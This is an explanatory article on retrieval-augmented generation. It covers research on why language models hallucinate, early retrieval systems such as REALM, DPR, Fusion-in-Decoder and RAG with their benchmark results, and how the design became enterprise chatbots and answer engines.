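# Retrieval-augmented generation: from research on hallucination to commercial answer engines

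## Why language models make things up and what retrieval changes

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building question-answering software. The system fetches documents relevant to a request and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. The name dates from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which joined a text generator to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. Companies now use RAG in enterprise chatbots, which answer questions from staff or customers using an organisation's own documents, and in answer engines such as Perplexity, ChatGPT search and Google's AI Overviews. Answer engines search the web and return a written answer with citations, either in place of a list of links or above one.

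### How a model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one of the more likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. The software does not look anything up during this process. After "The capital of France is", the word "Paris" gets nearly all of the probability because the training text contains that pairing many times. Parametric knowledge is what a model has stored in its weights during training, and a model that answers from it alone is answering closed-book.

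Language models learn grammar and facts by the same procedure, but grammar follows more regular patterns. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language post from the company behind ChatGPT, compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. Software can learn to tell cats from dogs if people label enough pictures. If people label each picture with the pet's birthday instead, the software will always make mistakes, because nothing in the picture predicts the date. Spelling has patterns that a model can learn, so larger models stop misspelling. An obscure person's date of birth follows no such pattern, but a date is still the fitting continuation after "was born on", so the model supplies one that reads as fluently as the correct date would. A false statement that a language model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

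Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the technical paper behind that post, argue that training and scoring both reward guessing. For training, they compare writing an answer with the easier job of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any model can be used for sorting by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They prove that after its first round of training, a model generates errors at a rate of at least about twice its sorting error, minus some usually small corrections. No pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, so the model will invent birthdays even if its training text contained no mistakes. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear there only once, one should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Developers then train the model further, partly to remove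 such errors, but they judge the result on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, while abstention (declining to answer for lack of knowledge or evidence) scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstention. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points, so guessing raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

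OpenAI illustrates the point by comparing two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors. The comparison shows that such a ranking favours guessing, but it is weaker evidence that rankings caused o4-mini to guess, since the two models differ in many other ways.

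Not everyone accepts that better scoring would help much. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a model cannot determine when to abstain, whatever the reward, because it has no mechanism for detecting that its answer lacks a basis. The strong form of this claim looks wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, meaning that the probabilities they assigned roughly matched how often they were right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely degrading performance, particularly in larger models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai,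 Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice each, and withheld an answer wherever the model judged its two attempts inconsistent. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so inconsistency is a rough signal of error, and a developer who acts on it gives up some correct answers.

### What the weights cannot contain

No model can answer every question from its parametric knowledge, however well its developer trains and scores it. Training text has a cutoff date (September 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-5), so the weights contain no information about later events. They also contain nothing from private documents, because the developer never had them.

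A customer might ask a small headphone shop's chatbot, "I opened my headphones 20 days ago. Can I still get my money back?" The shop accepts opened headphones for 14 days, so the right answer is no. A closed-book model has no record of that rule, but its training text contains the refund pages of many other shops. Many of those allow 30 days, so "Yes, you have 30 days" is a likely continuation. The shop could pay someone to train the model further on its own pages, but it would have to pay again after every policy change. Retrieval instead changes the text that the model receives with the question, without changing the model's weights.

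### One question through a retrieval system

Before the customer arrives, software splits the shop's help pages into passages, typically about a paragraph long. Short passages let the system pick out just the relevant rule but can lose the context needed to understand it, while long ones include irrelevant text. A separate model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. The passages and their embeddings go into the index, the searchable store of documents.

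When a question comes in, the same model computes an embedding for it. The retriever, the part of the system that selects documents, compares this embedding with those in the index. A common way to compare two embeddings is to multiply them number by number and add up the products; the higher the total, the closer the match. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three invented ones. The question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0).

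| Passage in the index | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Returns: "Unopened goods can come back within 30 days for a full refund. Opened headphones can come back within 14 days, less a 15% fee." | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| Warranty: "We repair or replace headphones that develop a fault within two years." | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 |
| Delivery: "Orders that reach us before noon leave the warehouse the same day." | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |

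For the returns passage, the sum is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0, or 0.96. If the shop has set its retriever to keep the two highest-scoring passages, it keeps returns and warranty and discards delivery.

The system now assembles the prompt, the text that the language model receives. It numbers the two passages and places them beside the customer's question. It also adds an instruction to answer only from the passages, cite a passage number after each claim, and say so if the passages do not contain the answer. Cheng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call this input-layer integration. They also describe designs that feed the retrieved material into the model's internal computations or use it to adjust the model's output probabilities.

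The language model that writes the answer is called the generator. It still writes one word at a time, but its probabilities now depend on a text that contains the shop's rule, which makes "14 days" a much more likely continuation. The generator writes "No, the limit for opened headphones is 14 days", followed by the number 1, which the software turns into a link to the returns page.

Telling the model to stay within the passages makes a faithful answer more likely but does not guarantee one. In this basic design, the model also predicts the citation number, just as it predicts the rest of the text. Unless the developer adds a separate check, the system does not compare the claim with the passage it cites.

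### Four ways the answer can still go wrong

The retriever may miss the right passage. If the shop had worded its second sentence "Once opened, 14 days, less a 15% fee", and the software had split the page just before it, that fragment would mention neither headphones nor returns. Its embedding could easily be further from the question than that of the warranty passage. The prompt would then contain the 30-day rule for unopened goods and the warranty terms, but not the rule for opened goods, which decides the case. Cheng and colleagues list selecting relevant material from large, noisy collections among the method's main unsolved problems.

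The result then depends on whether the generator abstains. Kalai and colleagues accept that studies have shown retrieval to reduce hallucinations, but they point out that their argument about scoring applies to any language model, including one with a search tool. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, guessing is still a better strategy than saying "I don't know" whenever the search doesn't return a clear answer. A generator tuned for such tests may well tell the customer that she has 30 days.

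The generator can also answer incorrectly when the retriever has found the right passage. Here the prompt contains the whole returns passage, but the generator answers "Yes, you can return them within 30 days" and links to the correct page. It has applied the limit for unopened goods to an opened pair. A customer who follows the link can discover the mistake if she reads as far as the second sentence.

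The source itself may also be wrong. Suppose the shop extended its limit for opened headphones to 30 days last Monday and nobody updated the index. The retriever finds the best passage available, and the generator reports it accurately and cites it correctly, but the customer still gets a false "no". Comparing the answer with its source would not expose this error, because the two agree.

Lastly, the generator may add something that no passage contains: "No, the limit for opened headphones is 14 days, but you can exchange them for store credit." Neither passage mentions store credit. Shops often offer it, so the training text makes it a natural ending for such a sentence, and the retrieved passages don't rule it out.

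### False and unsupported

A claim is unsupported if the cited or retrieved source does not back it, whether the claim is true or false. The outdated "no" is false but fully supported. The offer of store credit is unsupported, though it is true if the shop makes such exchanges. The misread 30-day limit is false and unsupported.

Researchers often use the word "hallucination" for all of this. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) applies it to content that is either unsupported or factually incorrect. Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood and mention a common alternative, output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. Their proof covers both definitions, but only because it assumes the training text has no errors and so can't support a false statement. A shop's index isn't guaranteed to be free of errors, and the open web certainly isn't. Checking a system's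 answers against its citations therefore measures whether they are supported, while checking them against the facts measures whether they are true, and a system can improve on one measure without improving on the other.

The researchers who developed retrieval in 2020 and 2021 presented it partly as a way to reduce invented facts, and it became the usual design for a large class of commercial products. Views differ on what their research changed. One view is that it made language models more truthful. Another is that it mainly let companies use the models for more tasks, by giving the models access to private documents and current events. A more skeptical view is that the products would have appeared without the research.

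## The first retrieval-augmented models, 2020 to 2021

The research behind RAG grew out of open-domain question answering, a task in which a system must find the answer to a factual question in a large collection such as Wikipedia. DrQA, a system from 2017, did this in two stages. A keyword search picked out articles, and a second program, the reader, marked the few words in them most likely to be the answer. By 2020 researchers had found that large language models could answer many such questions closed-book, meaning without looking anything up. Five papers from 2020 and 2021, mostly by researchers at Google and Facebook, combined the two approaches. All five used a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Later systems, such as OpenAI's WebGPT, searched the live web.

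Four of the papers report scores on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers of at most five tokens (words or word fragments). The score, called exact match, is the percentage of questions for which the system's answer is identical to an accepted one, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. Like most of the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, the test gives no credit for declining to answer. It also does not check whether the retrieved text supports the answer.

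These results are old and come from small models. Most of the retrieval systems had fewer than a billion parameters (weights), while GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, had 175 billion, and models have since advanced far beyond GPT-3. The error rates below therefore don't apply to current products. The details still matter because the claim that retrieval reduces hallucination started from these results.

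### REALM, Dense Passage Retrieval and Fusion-in-Decoder

In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) at Google trained a retriever and a language model together. Their software hid a name or date in a sentence, fetched passages from an index of 13 million Wikipedia passages, and had the model predict the missing words. Nobody labelled any passage as relevant. Training raised a passage's score for the sentence if the passage made the correct words more probable than the weighted average over all the passages did, and lowered it otherwise. In a sentence about drawing a triangle with straightedge and compass, BERT, a Google language model without retrieval, gave the hidden word "Fermat" a probability of about 1 in 90 trillion. REALM gave it 0.129, helped by a retrieved passage about another Fermat prime. Each adjustment to the retriever made the stored embeddings out of date, so a second process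 rebuilt the index about every 500 training steps. When rebuilds were 30 times rarer, exact match on the development questions fell from 38.2 to 28.7. On the Natural Questions test, REALM scored 40.4, against 34.5 for T5-11B, a closed-book Google model more than 30 times its size. That score may understate what the design can do, because later experiments, described in the survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), found that REALM had not been trained enough.

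Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, showed that a retriever could do well without elaborate training. Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR) embeds questions with one copy of BERT and passages with another. It scores each pair by the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adds the results. The researchers paired each training question with a passage that contained the answer and with others that did not, including one that shared many words with the question. They then adjusted both copies so that the right passage scored highest. They compared DPR with BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Keyword search has trouble linking a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage about the "villain Sauron", whereas embeddings can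 place the two close together. On Natural Questions, DPR's top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25, and 1,000 training questions were enough to overtake BM25. When a second model, called a reader, copied an answer out of the retrieved passages, it exactly matched an accepted answer for 41.5% of questions. BM25 won on only one of five test sets, SQuAD, where people had written the questions with the passage in front of them and so reused its words.

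Copying limits a system to answers that appear word for word in one passage. In *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, Izacard and Grave (2020) used a smaller version of T5 to write the answer instead. T5 has an encoder, which converts the input text into internal numbers, and a decoder, which writes the output from them. In their design, Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), the encoder processes each passage separately with the question, and the decoder then uses all the results together. The encoder's computing time therefore grows in proportion to the number of passages, rather than to the square of that number, as it would if it encoded them as one long text. This made it practical to use 100 passages at once. Going from 10 passages to 100 added 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, whereas most copying systems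 had stopped improving at 10 to 20. The larger FiD model, with 770 million parameters, scored 51.4 on Natural Questions.

### How the RAG model computed an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues published their paper in May 2020, between DPR and Fusion-in-Decoder. The paper shares three authors with DPR and uses DPR's retriever and its version of Wikipedia, the December 2018 edition cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. For a question *x*, the retriever scores a passage *z* by the dot product of their embeddings, **d**(*z*) · **q**(*x*), and keeps the highest-scoring passages. To turn the scores into weights, the system raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and scales the results so that they add up to 1. If the system keeps two passages and one scores 0.85 higher than the other, their weights are about 0.7 and 0.3.

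The generator was BART-large, a Facebook language model with about 400 million parameters, which its developers had trained to restore damaged text. The software joined the question to one retrieved passage, had BART compute probabilities for the answer, and did the same for each of the other passages. This differs from the headphone shop's system, which puts all its passages into a single prompt. Because BART processed one passage at a time, the system had to merge several sets of probabilities into one, and the paper gives two formulas for doing so:

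```
RAG-Sequence:  p(y|x) ≈ Σ_z [ p(z|x) × Π_i p(y_i | x, z, y_1 … y_(i-1)) ]

RAG-Token:     p(y|x) ≈ Π_i [ Σ_z p(z|x) × p(y_i | x, z, y_1 … y_(i-1)) ]
```

Here *y* is the answer, y_i is its *i*-th token, and p(z|x) is the weight of passage *z*. Σ_z is a sum over the retrieved passages, and Π_i is a product over the tokens of the answer. RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the whole answer under each passage and then averages over the passages, while RAG-Token averages over the passages at each token and then multiplies the results.

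In an invented example that shows why the order matters, someone asks who designed the town library. One passage, with weight 0.7, names John Smith, and another, with weight 0.3, names Mary Jones. The answer "John Jones", counting each name as one token, takes one token from each passage.

| Passage | Weight | Probability of "John" | Probability of "Jones" after "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names John Smith | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
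| Names Mary Jones | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

RAG-Sequence gives "John Jones" a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8, which is 0.126 + 0.024, or 0.150. RAG-Token gives it (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) × (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), which is 0.66 × 0.38, or 0.251.

Taken alone, the Smith passage would give "John Jones" a probability of 0.18, and the Jones passage would give it 0.08. The RAG-Sequence probability is an average of these two, so it cannot exceed the larger one. The RAG-Token probability is higher than both, although neither passage supports the answer. This happens because RAG-Token applies the original weights afresh at each token, so the Jones passage still has its full weight of 0.3 when the surname is generated. Under RAG-Sequence, once an answer starts with "John", about 95% of its probability so far comes from the Smith passage, which makes "Smith" the likely next word.

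The effect can change the ranking of the answers. If the remaining probability always goes to the other name, and the first name does not affect the surname, RAG-Sequence ranks "Mary Jones" (0.230) above "John Jones" (0.150). RAG-Token reverses that order, with "John Jones" at 0.251 and "Mary Jones" at 0.129. Both formulas still rank "John Smith" first, so the mixed name "John Jones" could come first only if the probabilities were closer.

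Some tasks require mixing. Lewis and Perez had the system write clues in the style of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where contestants guess a person or thing from a fact about it. For Hemingway, RAG-Token wrote a clue that combined *The Sun Also Rises* with *A Farewell to Arms*, although the two titles came from different passages. Each passage had the most influence at the start of its own title. Their influence then evened out, apparently because BART could finish the titles from its parametric knowledge. When the researchers gave BART the words "The Sun" without any passage, it completed the title correctly. A RAG answer can therefore combine retrieved text with knowledge from the model's weights in a single phrase, without indicating which words came from which source.

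The researchers trained the system on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, without indicating which passages it should retrieve. They updated BART and the question encoder but kept the passage embeddings fixed, so they did not have to keep rebuilding the index as REALM did. In early trials on story writing, however, the retriever began returning the same passages for every input, and the system then performed no better than BART alone. Lewis and Perez suggest that stories may depend less on facts, or that their length may have weakened the training signal to the retriever.

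They also tried adding an empty passage, as REALM had done, for cases where the search found nothing useful, but left it out because it did not improve results. An empty passage would only have let the system answer from its weights. The design gave the system no way to decline to answer an ordinary question.

### What the RAG model improved

| System on Natural Questions | How it produces the answer | Exact match |
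|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | Writes it closed-book | 34.5 |
| T5-11B with extra training on names and dates | Writes it closed-book | 36.6 |
| REALM | Copies it from a passage | 40.4 |
| DPR | Copies it from a passage | 41.5 |
| RAG-Token | Writes it from passages | 44.1 |
| RAG-Sequence | Writes it from passages | 44.5 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, larger model | Writes it from passages | 51.4 |

RAG-Sequence beat the basic closed-book T5-11B by ten points with 626 million parameters in total, about a seventeenth as many. That count excludes the index, which took up roughly 100 gigabytes of memory before compression and so offset part of the saving. Most of the ten-point gain came from retrieval, since DPR, which used the same retriever but a reader that copied answers from the retrieved text, was only three points behind. On the standard TriviaQA test, DPR was slightly ahead, at 57.9 to 56.8. RAG's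 advantage over closed-book models varied a good deal between tests. On WebQuestions, a set of questions drawn from Google's search suggestions, the better RAG model scored 45.5 and T5-11B with the extra training scored 44.7.

Search quality mattered a great deal. When Lewis and Perez replaced their retriever with BM25, a keyword search method, RAG-Sequence's score on the Natural Questions development set fell from 44.0 to 31.8. A small model with poor passages may therefore do worse than a large one with none. But Izacard and Grave scored 44.1 with keyword search by giving Fusion-in-Decoder 100 passages, so a generator that can use many passages makes up for much of what a weak retriever misses.

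RAG correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which none of its retrieved passages contained the answer. A system that copies answers from passages would score zero on these questions, and Lewis and Perez count the difference as an advantage of generating answers. Whether it is an advantage depends on what the system is for. Some of the correct answers may have followed from clues in the passages, but others probably came from BART's weights, which makes them true but unsupported. On the other 88.2% of these questions, RAG gave an answer that did not match the reference, where a cautious system would have abstained. RAG brought in evidence that closed-book models lacked, but unlike the earlier copying systems, it could also give an answer that no passage contained.

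Exact match is a poor measure of how much a model makes up in longer text, so the researchers also had people compare *Jeopardy!* clues from RAG-Token and BART. The judges saw 452 pairs without knowing which model wrote which clue, and they could look things up online. A clue counted as factual if trusted outside sources could corroborate it.

| Judgement on factuality | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
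| RAG better | 42.7% |
| BART better | 7.1% |
| Both good | 11.7% |
| Both poor | 17.7% |
| No majority among the judges | 20.8% |

(The paper's text gives 17% for pairs in which both clues were factual, but its table, which adds up to 100%, gives 11.7%.) The judges rated RAG's clue better six times as often as BART's, which is good evidence that retrieval helped BART with this task. BART could make crude mistakes, such as a clue that listed the three parts of *The Divine Comedy* as the Inferno, the Purgatorio and the Purgatorio. But this comparison does not give an error rate for RAG, because "RAG better" can mean that its clue was right and BART's wrong, or only that its clue was less wrong. In more than a sixth of pairs, the judges found both clues poor.

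The last experiment tested whether the model's answers could be updated by replacing its index. Lewis and Perez listed 82 world leaders whose positions had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and built two indexes, one from Wikipedia as of each date. They then asked the same trained model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index.

| Index in use | Named the 2016 office-holder | Named the 2018 office-holder |
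|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Swapping the index changed most of the answers without further training, which no closed-book model of the time could match. The same figures illustrate the problem of the shop with the outdated returns page. A user who asked in December 2018 and got answers from the 2016 index would have been given the previous leader's name 70% of the time, quite possibly with a supporting passage. Even with the right index, about three in ten answers were wrong, so the experiment is stronger evidence that retrieval makes a model easy to update than that it makes a model reliable.

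### Hallucination in conversation

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021), also from Facebook, applied the method to chatbots. Retrieval is harder in a conversation than for a single question because the system has to work out what to look up from several turns. The researchers used Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of two-person conversations in which one person had access to Wikipedia. For the main human evaluation, they chose topics that did not occur in the training data.

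The researchers collected 100 responses per model and had people judge each one. Judges marked a response as a hallucination if some of it was factually incorrect or mixed up ideas, and as knowledgeable if some of it was correct and informative, so a response could be both. They also said whether the response engaged them and made them want to continue the conversation. All the models in the table below used BART-large as the generator. FiD-RAG is Fusion-in-Decoder with a retriever first trained as part of a RAG model.

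| Model | Passages | Hallucination | Knowledgeable | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no retrieval | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

The paper's examples illustrate the 68.2% figure. In a conversation about the French footballer Thierry Henry, BART's response gave his year of birth as 1931 and said he had played for England's youth teams. RAG-Token's response gave the correct year, 1977. FiD-RAG's response called Henry the current manager of Monaco, which was true when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made but not when they wrote the paper, so the source supported a claim that was no longer true.

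The percentages may be biased, because the judges were researchers from the same lab as the authors. They also saw the retrieved passage that overlapped most with each response, and since BART retrieves nothing, they could probably tell its responses from the others. Such bias might account for a few points, but hardly for a fall from 68.2% to below 10%. Shuster and colleagues also used a measure that didn't rely on the judges' opinions, the word overlap between each response and the Wikipedia text that the human speaker had used at that point in the conversation. On unfamiliar topics BART scored 15.0, RAG-Token 20.8 and FiD-RAG 27.8. Across the models that people had judged, higher scores went with less hallucination, with a correlation of −0.95. The measure is only a proxy, since a response can be true without resembling the text the human speaker used.

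The differences among the retrieval models are less certain. With about 100 responses per model, a gap like the one between RAG-Sequence's 9.6% and RAG-Token's 17.0% could easily be due to chance. Shuster and colleagues suspect the effect is real, and think models that fuse information across documents are more prone to hallucinate. The John Jones example shows how that could happen. But FiD-RAG also combines passages, and with five of them it had the lowest rate of all. RAG-Token's method of combining passages may be more of a problem than combining them at all. It averages probabilities that BART has computed for each passage separately, whereas FiD's decoder works from all the passages at once and so at least has the information it needs to tell two people apart.

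FiD-RAG's rise from 7.9% with five passages to 19.8% with 25 is harder to attribute to chance. Izacard and Grave's scores had kept improving up to 100 passages, but their task was answering quiz questions, where each extra passage is another chance of finding the one short answer. In a conversation, extra passages bring in more people, dates and events that the generator can confuse. The word-overlap score also fell steadily on the development conversations about unfamiliar topics, from 25.5 with five passages to 16.6 with 100, which is not far above BART's score without retrieval.

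A larger generator did not help either. Shuster and colleagues compared three sizes of BlenderBot, a Facebook model built for conversation, all with retrieval. On familiar topics, the overlap score fell from 23.9 for the model with 90 million parameters to 20.2 for the one with 3 billion. They suggest that the larger model relied more on its conversational fluency and less on the passages. The result shows that a model can write better without using its sources more closely. But it comes from one family of old models and a proxy measure, so it is weak evidence about models that developers have since trained specifically to follow supplied text.

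Retrieval also made the models less engaging in conversation. BART, which made false statements in two thirds of its responses, had the highest engagement score of all the models tested. Most of the retrieval models scored between 4 and 14 points lower. The only one to come close, at 85.0%, was a variant that ran a separate search on the latest turn of the conversation, and its hallucination rate was 21.0%. Shuster and colleagues call the drops slight, attribute them to responses that stick too closely to the retrieved text, and conclude that improving factuality does not seem to reduce conversational ability. That conclusion is fair for consistency, on which most of the retrieval models did about as well as BART or better, but it is too generous for engagement, at least in the case of RAG-Sequence, which lost 14 points.

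### The reasons the authors gave

The papers had different aims. Guu and colleagues wanted to store knowledge in a more modular and interpretable form. They argued that storing facts in a model's weights makes it hard to tell which facts it contains and where, and that covering more facts requires an ever larger network. They added that users need to see where an answer came from in order to trust it. Karpukhin and colleagues presented their work as an improvement in search that in turn makes answers more accurate. Izacard and Grave were motivated by cost, since closed-book models do well only with billions of parameters, which makes them expensive to train and run.

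The first reason Lewis and Perez give for RAG in their abstract is that general language models perform worse than purpose-built systems on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. They then name two open problems, showing where an answer came from and updating what a model knows. The abstract does not mention hallucination, although it ends with a claim that RAG produces more factual language. The word first appears in the introduction, as the last of three drawbacks of closed-book models, after the difficulty of revising what they know and of explaining their output. In the broader impact statement at the end of the paper, Lewis and Perez say that grounding in Wikipedia makes the model hallucinate less, but warn that no source will ever be entirely factual.

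"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" also aimed to expand "the space of possible tasks" that one design can handle, according to its related-work section. These were research tasks such as question answering, fact-checking, dialogue and translation, for which earlier researchers had built separate retrieval systems. The paper used one design for several of them. On FEVER, a test in which a system must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it, RAG raised BART's accuracy from 64.0% to 72.5%. That was within 4.3 points of the best specialised system, which had needed training on the correct evidence. The impact statement also describes possible practical uses, including a RAG model with a medical index that answers open-ended questions on medicine, and models that help people do their jobs more effectively.

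The paper gives some support both to the view of RAG as a method for making models more truthful and to the view of it as mainly a way to use them for more things. The experiments fit the second view better. Most measure performance on a range of tasks, and one shows that the model's knowledge can be updated. The only direct evidence on invented facts is the comparison of *Jeopardy!* clues and some remarks on sample outputs. Still, a method designed for accuracy may end up mattering most for something else.

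A year later, Shuster and colleagues named hallucination as the problem in both the title and abstract of their paper. They described it as well known and unresolved in chatbots, and presented retrieval as an intuitively promising solution. They were concerned that a fluent chatbot will talk about almost any topic, including those on which its weights hold little reliable information.

Later writers have attributed this aim to the earlier work. *Augmenting LLMs with Knowledge* (2023), a survey of ways to prevent hallucination, includes REALM, though Guu and colleagues do not mention hallucination in their abstract. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) stays closer to the original reasons for using retrieval, citing the expense of updating models and the difficulty of tracing where their knowledge came from. It also distinguishes two lines of work. Much RAG research has tried to make an already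 trained model's answers more factual, while REALM and two successors from 2022, RETRO and Atlas, suggest that developers can move knowledge from the weights to an external store so that a smaller model can do the work of a larger one.

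## How the research design became enterprise chatbots and answer engines

Lewis and Perez had to train their 2020 RAG model for each new task. A company that wanted to do the same with its own documents needed questions paired with correct answers, computing time, and copies of the retriever and generator. The code was public, but the strongest generators were becoming unavailable for this kind of training. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API, which let a customer's software send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back. Customers could choose what text to send, but they could not train the model together with a retriever because they had no access to its weights.

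### Passages in the prompt

The simplest way around this is to leave the model alone and change its input. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, measured how well that works. The researchers, at the Israeli company AI21 Labs, took existing language models, put a retrieved passage in front of the text and let the model continue. In the notation used for RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token, the probability of a text *x* becomes:

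```
p(x) = Π_i p(x_i | [R(x_1 … x_(i-1)) ; x_1 … x_(i-1)])
```

R(…) is the passage the retriever returns for the text so far, and the semicolon means the software joins the two pieces of text. The formula no longer sums over passages or weights them. The retriever's scores only determine which passage goes into the prompt.

Ram and colleagues first measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Their software ran a new BM25 keyword search every four tokens, using the last 32 tokens as the query. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, retrieval improved the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 from 26.3 to 21.5, slightly better than a GPT-2 more than twice its size without retrieval (22.0). Meta's newer LLaMA models gained less. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 9.9 to 8.8, and the largest, with 33 billion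 parameters, only from 6.3 to 6.1. LLaMA's training text included Wikipedia and GPT-2's did not, so the larger LLaMA model may already have stored much of what the retrieved passages contained.

Ram and colleagues then tested question answering. With two passages from DPR in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 12.0% to 31.0% exact match on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, where it already answered more questions correctly without retrieval, it rose from 54.8% to 60.1%. Yet RAG-Sequence had scored 44.5% on Natural Questions in 2020 with about a twentieth of the parameters. Part of that gap arose because RAG-Sequence had been trained on the benchmark and had learned the short style of answer that exact match requires, while LLaMA had seen no examples. The method that products adopted still scored lower on the standard test than the trained system it replaced, but it let one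 general model work with any company's documents without further training. Ram and colleagues thought the need for training was a likely reason why retrieval had not yet spread widely.

Microsoft sells developers a version of this design through its search service, Azure AI Search. Microsoft's *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in Azure AI Search* describes "classic RAG" as a system that sends one query to the search service and passes the results to a language model. The table compares the 2020 design with typical products.

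| Part of the 2020 design | In typical products |
|---|---|
| Index of short passages | Kept for company documents; answer engines draw on a web search index |
| Search by embeddings | Kept, usually combined with keyword search |
| Training the question encoder and generator together | Dropped in favour of a general model |
| Running the generator on each passage and summing the probabilities | Dropped; all the passages go into one prompt |
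| No second ranking of the passages | A reranker often sorts them again |
| One search per question | Kept in simple systems; newer ones run several |

With all the passages in one prompt, the generator can compare them, as Fusion-in-Decoder's decoder could. But the system no longer gives each passage an explicit weight, so a developer cannot tell from the retriever's scores which passage shaped the answer. Classic products also dropped the joint training of 2020, in which wrong answers during training changed how the question encoder searched, so a wrong answer now changes nothing until a developer investigates it.

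### Splitting and searching a company's documents

An enterprise chatbot follows the same steps as the headphone shop's system, plus several needed for handling thousands of documents. The first step, splitting documents into passages, can separate a passage from words it needs, as in the shop's case. Anthropic's 2024 engineering post *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* gives the example of a passage from a financial filing that reports 3% revenue growth without naming the company or the quarter. Even if a search finds the passage, the generator can't determine whose revenue it describes.

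Anthropic's remedy is to have a language model use the whole document to write 50 to 100 tokens of context for each passage, and to add that context to the passage before indexing. The shop's fragment "Once opened, 14 days, less a 15% fee" would get a line explaining that it comes from the returns policy for headphones. Anthropic put the one-time cost at $1.02 per million tokens of documents, or roughly four dollars for 10,000 pages at its estimate of about 400 tokens per page.

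The system then has to search the passages quickly. Lewis and Perez had 21 million, and computing a dot product with each one for every question would be slow. A vector database stores embeddings in a structure that avoids most of this work. One common structure, which Lewis and Perez also used, links each embedding to some of its neighbours and arranges the links in layers. The top layer contains few embeddings, with long distances between them. The software starts there and keeps moving to the neighbour closest to the question until no neighbour is closer, then drops to a layer with more embeddings and repeats the process. This takes far fewer comparisons, but it can miss the best match. Companies such as Pinecone sell vector databases, and makers of older databases have added vector search. A chatbot can also run without a vector database. Microsoft notes that an index need not contain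 embeddings.

Embeddings can match a question about the "PTO policy" to documents that use "time off", but they do less well with exact strings. For a question about error code TS-999, an embedding search may return passages about error codes in general, while BM25 looks for that exact string. Ram and colleagues found that BM25 chose better passages for their models than three embedding retrievers did. Karpukhin and colleagues had found the reverse for DPR, but DPR, unlike those three, had been trained on questions with known answers. A company with unusual documents and no labelled questions is closer to the situation Ram and colleagues tested, which is a good reason to run both kinds of search.

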